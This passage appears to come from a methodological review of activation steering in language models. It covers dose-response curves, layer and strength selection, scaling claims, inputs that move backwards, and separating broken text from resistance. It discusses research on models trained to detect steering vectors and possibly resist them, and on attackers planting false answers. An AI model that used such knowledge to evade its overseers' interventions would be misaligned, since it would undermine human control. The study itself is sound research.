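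Aparin and Gaintseva found that the direction of an activation carries the concept. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of models with 1B to 70B parameters. Rescaling every activation to the same length barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. For one sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.0% with the original activations and 92.5% with the rescaled ones. Classifiers trained on only the length did about as well as guessing.

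Activation length did affect how much strong steering damaged the models. The researchers turned every activation to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, then compared keeping its original length with making it 20% longer. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose to about 152 times its unsteered level at the original length and 84 times at the greater length, while the score for the target concept changed by less than two percentage points. Both increases are severe. At a cosine of 0.3, where perplexity rose only about 1.7-fold, the extra length made almost no difference. Length therefore matters most at strengths that a resistance study should avoid.

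Matching the angle does not fully solve the comparison problem either. Pinto steered Llama-3.1-8B both in ordinary chat and as an agent with tools. The average cosine between the activations and the steering direction was −0.33 in chat and −0.18 in the agent setting. The coefficient predicted from the starting angle and length was about 40% smaller for the agent than for chat, but the coefficient the agent needed was about 20% larger. A study should report the fraction and preferably the change in angle, but it still has to measure how the effect varies with strength in each model.

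### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the measured effect against steering strength. In many steering studies the curve is an inverted U, with the effect growing, peaking and then shrinking. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found this pattern for trait expression in a study of 50 behaviours. Wu and colleagues found it for concepts such as Paris, even after they expressed strength as a fraction.

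*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how increasing steering strength affects a simplified language model. The average probability of the target concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve without falling. The probability of most individual words rises and then falls, because stronger steering concentrates the probability on fewer and fewer of them. The model's overall prediction error also grows, at first with the square of the strength, so doubling a low strength roughly quadruples the added error.

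They also proved that at extreme steering strengths, a real transformer gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the prompt. The final rescaling step removes the length of the activation, so once αv is far longer than everything else in the stream, only the direction of v remains. In tests on eleven models, the concept score mostly followed the predicted S-shape. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

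Whether a score falls at high steering strength depends partly on what it measures. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), stronger steering of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct tended to keep raising the concept score, but beyond a certain range it noticeably reduced fluency and instruction following. A combined score peaked at moderate strengths. Ordinary damage to the model's output is expected to lower such a score at high strength, so a drop alone is not a sign of resistance.

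Some curves have other shapes. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the vector for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at intermediate strengths, then produced a stable new pattern of behaviour at high ones. Someone who stopped at an intermediate strength could mistake this for resistance. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, but didn't produce the intended alternative at any strength. That result gives no reason to keep raising the strength, and the vectors themselves are the more likely cause of the failure.

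Comparing models at a single strength can't show whether one needs stronger steering (lower potency, in pharmacology) or has a smaller maximum effect (lower efficacy). Suppose the effect peaks at 40 percentage points in two models, at a fraction of 0.2 in model A and 0.6 in model B. At 0.2, B might show only 15 points to A's 40, so B would appear resistant. At 0.6, A might have fallen to 10 points while B reaches 40, so A would appear resistant.

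Pinto found such reversals within single models by dividing the steering effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. In all five combinations of model and goal scored this way, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Qwen2.5-7B steered towards one goal, it ranged from 0.84 to 10. A researcher who tested only one strength could have reported that steering was ten times as effective in the agent setting as in chat, or slightly less effective.

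Pinto fitted a curve only when there were at least five strengths, spanning at least a fourfold range and including values on both sides of the half-effect point. Even then, the fit can be wrong. For one OLMo-2-7B vector, the fitted curves implied that the agent setting needed a coefficient about 20 units higher than chat, but the measured points crossed the half-effect point 3.6 units lower. The fit had included strengths at which the agent's text had already collapsed, so it helps to plot the individual points.

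### Choosing the layer and strength on held-out data

The effect also depends on the layer, so researchers usually search over combinations of layer and strength and keep the best one. If they report the effect on the same examples they used for the search, the result will be too high, because the best combination was selected partly by luck. Wu and colleagues searched three layers and five strengths for each model in their main series. If none of those 15 combinations had any effect and their errors were independent, the best measured effect would still average about 1.7 standard errors above zero. This bias grows with the number of combinations, so searching every layer would favour larger models, which have more layers.

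The remedy is to choose the steering strength and layer on some examples and measure their effect on others. Wu and colleagues divided their 24 concepts into four groups. They chose the best combination on three groups, measured its effect on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj tried every layer at coefficients of +1 and −1, then tested nine coefficients in a nine-layer window around the best layer. Raj kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. For the strength, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest gain among those that kept the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. On separate test questions, the 109 chosen interventions shifted the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, against 0.125 on the questions used for selection. The correlation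 between the two sets of gains was 0.945, so a setting chosen this way usually keeps its effect on new questions of the same type.

In Raj's study, the best layers lay between 35% and 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Steering all four at 40% depth would have made Qwen2.5 look harder to steer. Wu and colleagues found the best results about 80% of the way through all five models in their main series. That was the deepest layer in their main search, but late layers also worked best in a separate test that went to 90%. Their best layers were probably later because they measured the probability of a concept's own words, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", which a late layer can affect almost directly, whereas Raj measured behaviours such as sycophancy. A layer from one study is therefore a poor default for another, even in the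 same model.

The limit on side effects also affects how steerable a model appears. When Raj allowed a loss of only one percentage point on the benchmarks, the best permitted strength was zero for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. With a limit of three points, the best strength was zero for only one combination. The models were the same in both cases, so a table of the strict results alone could give a very misleading impression of resistance.

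For a study of recovery, the strength also has to be chosen using text the model generates. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then looking for the best effect below it. That limit can be low. When Wu and colleagues added the Paris vector to Llama-3.1-8B at a fraction of 0.2, the model wrote a fluent story that included the Eiffel Tower, but at 0.35 it only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". Four of the five strengths in their main search were 0.5 or higher. Those strengths may be fine for measuring word probabilities, but they could be useless for studying whether a response returns to its task. The limit also varies between concepts, which is a good reason to calibrate each vector separately, as McKenzie and colleagues did for each SAE latent in their study of restarts.

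### Do larger models resist more?

The claim that resistance grows with size rests largely on *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, the study in which refusal vectors lost effect as Llama 2 grew. Ali and colleagues tried every layer on multiple-choice questions, but they did not vary the strength. They fitted the peak effect with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

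where x is the number of parameters in billions. They suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters.

The curve has three adjustable numbers and summarises three models, so its close fit is no evidence for its shape. It gives effects of 0.208 at 7B, 0.091 at 13B and 0.081 at 70B. Nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models, which doesn't match the proposed explanation well. Llama 2 has 32, 40 and 80 layers at the three sizes, and steering worked best about 40% of the way through, which leaves about 19, 24 and 48 layers after the vector. The effect fell by more than half between 19 and 24 remaining layers, but hardly changed between 24 and 48.

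Other explanations are at least as plausible. Ali and colleagues did not scale the vector to the residual stream, so steering may have been relatively weaker in the two larger models. Refusal may also have had less room to rise, since a model that already refuses 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. Ali and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at every model size.

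Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the steering strength in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Averaged over behaviours, positive steering increased the matching answers up to a coefficient of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. The 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched horizontally, with a peak of the same height, so the larger model would have seemed harder to steer at a coefficient of 1. Because this study used a different generation of Llama, it doesn't show that Llama 2 follows the same pattern. But it shows how testing at one strength could produce the decline in Llama 2 even if the maximum effect didn't fall.

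A stretched curve can have more than one cause. If the residual stream is three times as long relative to the vector in the larger model, the units alone will stretch the curve threefold. But the larger model would also need three times the strength to reach the same peak if its later layers removed two-thirds of any added vector. Expressing strength as a fraction of the residual norm would help separate these cases. If the curves then lined up, the units would explain the stretch, but if the 70B curve remained stretched, passive attenuation and counteraction would both still be possible.

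Hao and colleagues also report that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering, because the 70B model's text stayed coherent at higher coefficients. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their 70B model's score fell by 8.4% relative to its baseline while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%, at a coefficient of 2 with vectors built from 89 examples. Aparin and Gaintseva also found more damage in a 70B model when they matched the angle across models. At a cosine of 0.5, its perplexity rose to 19 times its unsteered level, compared with an average of 8 times across their models. Greater tolerance in one test is therefore not good evidence that a model is robust to steering in general.

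Wu and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built each concept's vector from the difference between sentences about the concept and neutral sentences. They then measured how much the vector raised the difference in log-probability between the concept's words and those of a matched control, such as Tokyo for Paris. A concept passed if its own vector raised this difference, the control's vector reversed it, and random vectors did neither.

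The first experiments used a deliberately uncalibrated method, with a raw coefficient, a fixed layer and the probability of the first target token. With this method, steering seemed to become steadily more effective from 0.6B to 14B in the Qwen3 series, the opposite of the trend in Llama 2. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times that of the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. The same coefficient therefore made a change more than twice as large, relative to the residual stream, in some models as in others.

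Using fractions did not settle the matter while the layer stayed fixed. At two-thirds depth and a fraction of 1, the pass rate jumped up and down with size. Choosing the layer and strength on held-out concepts gave a steadier result:

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate at fixed setting | Held-out pass rate | Held-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | +17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | +6.9 |
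| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | +13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | +13.1 |

Part of the improvement may come from using more concepts. The held-out rates use 24, while the fixed-setting rates appear to come from an initial set of eight, since they are all multiples of one-eighth, allowing for rounding. With eight concepts, a single concept could move a rate by 12.5 percentage points.

The held-out effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6B and 14B, so the interval over the whole series runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3, compared with an average effect of about 12. Taken at face value, this is consistent with a moderate increase in steerability with size, but not with a large decline.

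That interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size in general. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling concepts, which shows how much the slope might change with other concepts in the same five models. Those models come from separate training runs that may differ in more than size. An ordinary regression on the five average effects in the table gives nearly the same slope, 0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, so with only five models, a steep decline or a steep rise remains possible.

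Wu and colleagues also tried to identify which measurement choice had created the apparent rise. They compared raw with normalised strength, and a fixed with a held-out setting, in all four combinations. None showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 with raw strength and a fixed setting (interval −0.02 to +0.62), and +0.31 with normalised strength and a held-out setting (interval −2.87 to +4.05). They conclude that the rise appears only when raw units, a fixed setting and the first-token measure are combined.

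The four combinations support only part of that conclusion. All of them used the improved measure of the effect instead of the first-token probability, so we can't tell from them whether correcting only the units or only the setting would have been enough. The interval for the uncorrected combination barely includes zero. The interval with both corrections is about eight times as wide as in the main analysis, which the researchers attribute to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should widen the interval by at most a factor of about 1.4, so something else probably differed between the two analyses.

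The steering effect was smaller in the largest Llama and Qwen models in the study, but this may not mean that larger models resist more. The effect was +11.0 in Llama-3.1-8B but +4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B, and +13.1 in Qwen3-14B but +4.9 in Qwen3-32B. Gemma-2 showed no such drop, with +21.0 at 9B and +22.9 at 27B. Wu and colleagues advise against reading a trend into these figures, because they searched only two layers and three strengths for the models of 24B and above. The lowest strength was 0.5, so if the best strength for Llama-3.1-70B is 0.25, they missed it. They also ran these models at reduced numerical precision, but that made little difference at 32B. The effect was clearly above zero in all five large models, so steering still works at that scale, though it may be weaker. The obvious next step is to repeat the full search on the large models.

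Even a flat trend in this test would be weak evidence about recovery. The Qwen3 models in the series had no chat training, and the test measured word probabilities on neutral prompts such as "My favourite...is". Nothing in those prompts opposed the vector, and the test could not show a model drifting off a task and returning to it. If resistance comes from training a model to stay on task, it could increase with model size without appearing in these results.

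To test whether resistance grows with size, researchers would need to measure the full dose-response curve for several chat models from one family, expressing steering strength as a fraction of the residual norm and choosing the layer separately for each model. If the steering effect peaked lower in the larger models, on prompts where the text remained readable, the choice of strength would be a much less likely explanation than it is for any of the Llama 2 results. The lower peak could still come from a weaker vector or from inputs that respond in opposite directions.

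## Inputs that move in the opposite direction

Even a sound vector, added at a well-chosen strength and layer, can move the model away from the intended behaviour on some inputs. If this happens on enough inputs, the opposite effects cancel out in the average, and the model appears to barely respond to steering.

### Measuring steerability for each input

Tan and colleagues introduced the usual way to measure this. For each question they compute m(λ), the logit difference between the matching answer and the other one, at seven values of the steering multiplier λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. They then fit a straight line. The slope of the line for a single question is its per-input steerability. Since the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the slope is simply

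s = Σ λ m(λ) / Σ λ² = (1/7) Σ λ m(λ)

An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, and the anti-steerable fraction is the share of test inputs with negative slopes.

Suppose a vector moves the logit difference by +2.0 on 60 inputs and by −2.5 on the other 40. The average is (60 × 2.0 − 40 × 2.5)/100, or +0.2, although every input moved by at least ten times that amount. If the model had barely responded, the individual effects would cluster around +0.2, so a histogram would distinguish the two cases. An experimenter who saw only the average might double the steering strength. If the response is linear, that would move the 40 inputs by −5.0 and raise the average only to +0.4.

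Braun and colleagues instead count an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector at a multiplier of 1 lowers its logit difference. The two definitions disagree when steering does general damage. For example, if adding and subtracting the vector lower the logit difference by the same amount, the slope is zero, so only the single-strength definition counts the input as anti-steerable. The fractions of anti-steerable inputs found by the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

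### Two clusters of inputs, and the answer's letter

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, mostly about personas and AI risk, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset. In datasets with high typical steerability, such as one on corrigibility, the per-input values usually formed a single peak. In datasets with low typical steerability, such as one on preferring immediate rewards, they more often formed two clusters. One cluster was sometimes below zero, which helps explain why almost half of the inputs in some datasets were anti-steerable.

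Some property of the inputs probably divides the two clusters, since random variation around a small effect would give one peak. Tan and colleagues found that part of the explanation was which label marked the answer that matched the behaviour. They had randomised whether A or B, and Yes or No, stood for the behaviour, so the training data favoured neither label. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was B, while a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Most datasets were easier to steer towards Yes than No, but neither A nor B had a general advantage. The labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

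In a simple model, an answer's label can reverse the effect of steering. Let c be the change due to the answer's meaning and f the change in favour of the letter B. The slope is then c + f when the matching answer is B and c − f when it is A. With c = 0.5 and f = 1.5, the slopes are +2.0 and −1.0. If the matching answer is B in half of the examples and A in the other half, then half of the dataset is anti-steerable and the average slope is a weak +0.5.

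Balancing the training pairs removes the letter's contribution to the vector only if the activation difference between A and B is equally large in both halves of the data. Even then, later layers may process the vector in a way that affects one letter more than the other.

Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The models differ in size, architecture and training data, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the datasets rather than from resistance specific to one model. However, the correlation does not rule out resistance that both models acquired through similar safety training.

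### Newer models and free text

Braun and colleagues found that about a third of inputs moved backwards in Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. For newer models, the most informative results come from *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026), which compares ordinary steering, using one vector at one layer for every input, with two methods that adapt to the input. The first method uses contrastive vectors and a small network that predicts the best layer for each prompt. The second predicts a separate vector for each prompt and applies it at a fixed layer. The table gives the share of inputs with a positive slope.

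| Model and test | Same vector and layer | Predicted layer | Predicted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiple choice | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, multiple choice | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | 52% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, truthful answers | 52% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, safe answers | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The pattern clearly persists in a newer and larger model. The average slope in Qwen3-32B was only 0.23, against 1.26 and 1.49 in the two older models, and the signs of slopes close to zero are nearly random. The 52% for Qwen3-32B therefore does not mean that almost half of its inputs moved strongly backwards. Predicting the layer for each input raised the average slope to 0.99, so using a single layer for all inputs was a large part of the problem.

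Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search on the worst datasets and found that the best layer hardly changed, but that search averaged over inputs. Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer for an individual input was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steering each input at its own best layer increased the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Part of that gain comes from choosing the best result among 32 or 40 layers, since even a poor vector will probably look good at one of them. Gadgil and colleagues also trained a predictor on other inputs to choose the layer for each input. Its results are better evidence because of that separation, and the gains were smaller, at about 19% and 12%.

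The last two rows of the table extend the result to longer answers only in a limited sense, because Gadgil and colleagues measured the probabilities the model assigned to a good and a bad reference answer, not the text it wrote.

Adjusting the strength for each prompt doesn't remove the problem either. When Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, the logit difference improved on just over 77% of prompts. On the rest, nearly a quarter, it didn't change or moved the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai used Tan and colleagues' slope on six newer models, but only for dataset averages, so we can't tell from their results how many inputs reversed.

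Reversal does occur in text that newer models write, though the clearest evidence concerns whole vectors. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of their vectors detected a concept very well but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen separated examples with and without the behaviour almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), yet each increase in strength made the model less wealth-seeking. The researchers picked the most strongly reversed vectors for each model and concept, so their 45 examples show that such vectors exist but not how common they are. Good separation in the training activations predicts fewer anti-steerable inputs, but it evidently does not prevent a vector from being reversed.

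### Does a reversed effect show the model pushing back?

A steering vector can consistently move a model in the wrong direction without anything opposing it, so a reversed effect is not necessarily better evidence of resistance than a weak one. Torop and colleagues' results for truthfulness in Gemma are an example. Without steering, the model's truthfulness score was 0.71. Steering many heads at once to make it less truthful raised the score to 0.75, and steering towards truthfulness left it at 0.71. This could have been mistaken for resistance to being made less truthful. But once the researchers reversed the sign in the heads they had identified as inverted, the same method steered the model as intended, lowering the score to 0.65 or raising it to 0.82.

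The argument fails because a misaligned direction also predicts a consistent reversal. For a small vector αv, the change in the logit difference is approximately

Δm ≈ α g(x) · v

where g(x) is the gradient, the direction in activation space that raises the logit difference fastest for input x. If v makes an angle of more than 90° with g(x), the effect is negative. And because g(x) depends on the input, one vector can help on some prompts and backfire on others.

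Gadgil and colleagues construct a tiny network in which the same steering vector lowers one input's score and raises another's. The two inputs, with activations (0, 0) and (0, 16), both start with a score of −1 for the target behaviour. Each unit of the first number adds 2 to the score. The second number lowers the score by 0.75 per unit between 0 and 4, has no effect between 4 and 12, and raises it by 0.75 per unit above 12. The steering vector is (1, 4). It moves the first input to (1, 4), which adds 2 and subtracts 3, so the score falls to −2. It moves the second input to (1, 20), which adds 2 and another 3, so the score rises to 4. The opposite effects come from the changes in slope in the researchers' scoring rule, not from anything in the network that reacts to the vector. The many non-linear layers of a real model could produce similar changes in slope.

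Directions in real models do seem to vary in this way. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* estimated the direction that most promotes a concept in one context, then tested it in another. On average, the direction kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. These averages are positive, so they explain weak effects more directly than reversed ones, but an average close to zero makes some negative cases likely. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) likewise attribute backfiring to the assumption that one direction suits every context.

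However, a negative effect doesn't rule out resistance, because the gradient reflects everything that happens after the vector is added, including any component that counteracts it. Torop and colleagues found that their inverted vectors moved later attention heads away from the concept before the model generated any text. They treat this as a sign of the reversal rather than an explanation for it, which seems right, since either misalignment or counteraction could produce it.

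Prompts that oppose the vector test resistance more directly, but the results are mixed. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, 83% of inputs had positive slopes under the standard prompt. The share fell to 69% when Gadgil and colleagues added a statement that the model did not have the target behaviour, whether in the system message or the user's message. This fall may partly reflect resistance, but some of it comes from changing the prompt at all, because adding a statement that the model did have the behaviour also lowered the share, to 77% or 78%.

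With vectors predicted for each prompt, 88% of inputs had positive slopes even when the system message opposed the behaviour, the same share as under the standard prompt. An ill-fitting vector is therefore a good explanation for the earlier fall. The share was only 72% when the opposing statement was in the user's message. That could reflect resistance, or the predicted vectors may have transferred badly to a new kind of prompt.

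### Checks on the inputs that reversed

For free text, noise is the first explanation to check when an input seems to move backwards. Suppose steering raises the probability of a behaviour from 30% to 40% on every input. With one response per condition, 18% of inputs will show the behaviour only without steering and so appear to have moved backwards. Twenty responses per condition hardly help, because they mainly turn ties into small differences in either direction. It takes about 200 to bring the figure below 2%. Another approach needs fewer responses: use half of them to pick out the reversed inputs, then measure the effect of steering on those inputs with the other half. If the reversal disappears, it was noise. Multiple-choice logits don't need this check, since the same prompt gives essentially the same logits every time.

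The scoring scale also has to distinguish a neutral answer from the opposite behaviour, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) does in its judging instructions. Otherwise an answer that drops the subject can be scored as a reversal.

The unsteered model may also have been at its ceiling already. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives, under simplifying assumptions, that steering adds the same amount to a concept's log-odds regardless of their starting value. Adding 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but it raises 99.75% only to 99.97%, which nobody would notice in the text. In an example from *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026), Llama had to complete a sentence about what Bob rode in Egypt. The unsteered model already wrote "camel", so steering could change only the wording around it.

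The ceiling is the likely cause if the logit difference rises while the text stays the same, but it can't explain a fall in the logit difference. Judges' scores need more care because an input that already has the top score can only stay there or drop, so noise alone can look like a reversal.

For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter should also present each question twice, with the answer labels swapped the second time. In the simple model above, the average of the two slopes is the effect of meaning, c, and half of their difference is the effect of the letter, f. Slopes of +2.0 and −1.0 give c = 0.5, so the effect of meaning is in the intended direction and the letter caused the reversal. If c is negative, the effect of meaning is itself reversed and needs another explanation. For Yes/No questions, the experimenter can do the same check by rewording the statement so that the matching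 answer changes.

Reversing the vector's sign shows whether the input responds to the direction at all. Raj did this for three behaviours in free text, and the average scores illustrate three different outcomes:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

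Sycophancy rose when the vector was added and fell when it was subtracted, as expected. Hallucination rose by the same amount in both cases, which suggests that the vector disturbed the model without controlling the behaviour. Refusal fell in both cases, though only slightly when the vector was added. This could happen if the model countered a push towards refusal but not a push away from it, but general disturbance could have the same result. Testing random vectors of equal length would help to tell these explanations apart. If the random vectors also lower refusal, there is no need to assume that the model opposed the steering.

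Anti-steerable inputs often show a fourth pattern, in which adding the vector reduces the behaviour and subtracting it increases the behaviour. The simplest explanation is that the direction is wrong for those inputs. But a component that overcorrects for steering in either direction would produce the same result, so even this pattern does not rule out counteraction.

The most informative check is to rebuild the vector using only the inputs that reversed. Suppose the useful direction is (3, 1) for 60% of inputs and (−3, 1) for the rest. Averaging over all inputs gives the vector (0.6, 1). Its dot product is +2.8 with the majority's direction and −0.8 with the minority's, so it moves the minority backwards. A vector built from the minority alone would move those inputs the right way. *IDEEA* (2026) steers in a related way, by matching each input to clusters of activations instead of applying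 one vector to everything.

In a resistance study, the experimenter should form clusters from unsteered activations, build a vector within each cluster, and test it on held-out inputs. Vectors from small clusters are noisy, so the experimenter should compare each one with a vector built from a random set of the same number of inputs. If the cluster's vector works and the random set's vector fails, the original direction was wrong for those inputs and there is no resistance to explain. If both fail, the layer may still be wrong, or the behaviour may have no single direction at that layer. The best candidates for resistance are inputs that keep moving backwards under a vector that works on their close neighbours, especially if they differ from those neighbours mainly in that their task opposes the vector.

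## Separating broken text from resisted steering

A scorer who checks only for the target behaviour will give gibberish the same score as a response in which the model stayed on its task. Resistance can then appear to grow with steering strength when the text is only becoming less coherent.

### Why strong steering breaks text

During training, the later layers of a model learn to process the activations that earlier layers produce from real text. Those activations fill only a small part of the space of possible activations, often called the activation manifold. A long enough steering vector pushes an activation well outside this region, where the later layers were not trained and may not work properly.

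However, a steered activation can leave the natural region without breaking the text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how the model is initialised, that a steered activation almost never matches one that a real prompt could produce. Weakly steered text is usually readable, so the distance from the region must matter too. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) supports this. It used a separate generative model to move steered activations back towards the natural region, which improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency in a Llama 8B model steered with SAE latents.

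Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate a model's preference for the target concept from its utility, meaning its ability to write a coherent answer to the task. One of their examples of low utility is a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". It still leans positive, but it is useless as a review. They treat the probability of an answer that shows the concept as a product:

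P(target answer) = P(utility) × P(preference)

If steering raises the preference from 50% to 95% while utility falls from 90% to 30%, the probability of a target answer drops from 45% to 28.5%. Someone who measured only target answers would think the steering had backfired.

The preference itself can also shrink. Xu and colleagues multiply the effect of steering by a factor D, which falls as the activation moves away from the natural region:

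D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference log-odds = (kα + c) D(α) + b

α is the steering strength, α₀ is the strength at which the activation lies closest to the natural region, and k measures how well the vector matches the preference. L and p set how quickly D falls, and b and c are constants. With k = p = 1, L = 4 and the other constants at zero, the log-odds are 0.8 at a strength of 1, 1.0 at 2 and 0.8 at 4. The effect peaks and then declines even though the formula has no term for resistance.

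These curves matched the results from two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, very closely. But each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, because the researchers fit D separately for positive and negative strengths. The close match is therefore only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered models towards fear or sadness and away from toxicity. At high strengths, the steering effect levelled off while the text became much less fluent and much more repetitive.

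### Does detecting steering help a model resist it?

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, November 2025, later revised) is a good example of how broken text can distort a comparison. The study tests whether a model can learn to notice steering and whether noticing helps it resist.

One study fine-tuned seven chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. Half of the detection examples contained a vector whose concept the model had to name. The others contained a vector that didn't match the concept suggested in the prompt, a random vector of equal length, or no vector.

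The next test used 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Llama 3 8B had the lowest detection rate, at 43.3%. None of the models reported a vector in this test when there wasn't one.

Detection depended on both the strength and the direction of the vector. Gemma 2 9B detected no vectors at a coefficient of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. With vectors of equal length from other extraction methods, it detected between 64% and 96% for methods whose vectors had a cosine of about 0.7 or more with the contrastive vector, but at most 9% for methods with a cosine below 0.3. The training had evidently taught the model to detect a family of directions rather than disturbance in general.

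To test resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions from PopQA and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They built contrastive vectors towards the wrong answers, separately for the base and trained versions of each model, and matched the vectors' lengths. They then steered five of the models at six coefficients between 4 and 32 and recorded how often each gave the targeted wrong answer. The table shows this rate averaged over the six coefficients, along with each trained model's detection rate.

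| Model | Detection after training | Wrong answers, base | Wrong answers, trained | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 4.3 |

All five trained models gave the targeted wrong answer more often than their base versions, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that the base models increasingly produced garbled or off-topic text at high steering strengths, while the trained models stayed fluent. At a coefficient of 32, 55% of responses from the base Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. Those responses counted as failures of steering, which made the base model look more resistant even though it hadn't given the correct answer either.

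Broken text at that one strength can't explain the whole 13.6-point gap for this model. The table averages over six strengths, so 55% broken responses at one of them can lower the base model's average by at most 55/6, or about 9 points. Broken responses at the other five strengths could account for the rest, but it's hard to tell whether they do, because the study gives the share of broken responses only for this model at that one strength.

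Fine-tuning may also have damaged the models' knowledge. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase in wrong answers, fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model that has lost a fact might give a plausible wrong answer even if the vector has little effect. The PopQA test had no unsteered condition to show how often this happened.

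The researchers suggest that detection training may itself make models easier to steer, partly because Gemma had both the largest increase in steerability and what they call the strongest detection. With only five models, however, there is no clear relationship between the two. Qwen 2.5 32B detected more vectors than Gemma but had about half the increase, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% but had the smallest increase. On harmful requests, a trained model also complied more often than its base version, but part of that difference existed before steering.

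The study gives no sign that detecting a vector helps a model resist it. It also doesn't establish that the trained models are less resistant, because it doesn't report how often each model answered correctly. The rate of targeted wrong answers is a poor measure of resistance, though it is a sensible measure for someone worried about an attacker planting a false answer, since garbled text is little use to the attacker.

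In an online summary, also called *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa write that they don't expect these gaps to persist in a sufficiently advanced model. They also report trouble keeping models fluent when training them to reject steering. Anyone who trains a model to resist steering will therefore need to check that it hasn't just learned to produce broken text when steered.

### Scoring three outcomes instead of two

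A better method is to sort responses into those that show the target behaviour, those that do the original task and those that are broken. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the vector pushes towards London, then "London" is the target, "Paris" is the original task and "Lon Lon the of" is broken. A fluent "Berlin" fits none of these groups. If such answers are common, they need a fourth group, because they neither show the target behaviour nor do the original task correctly.

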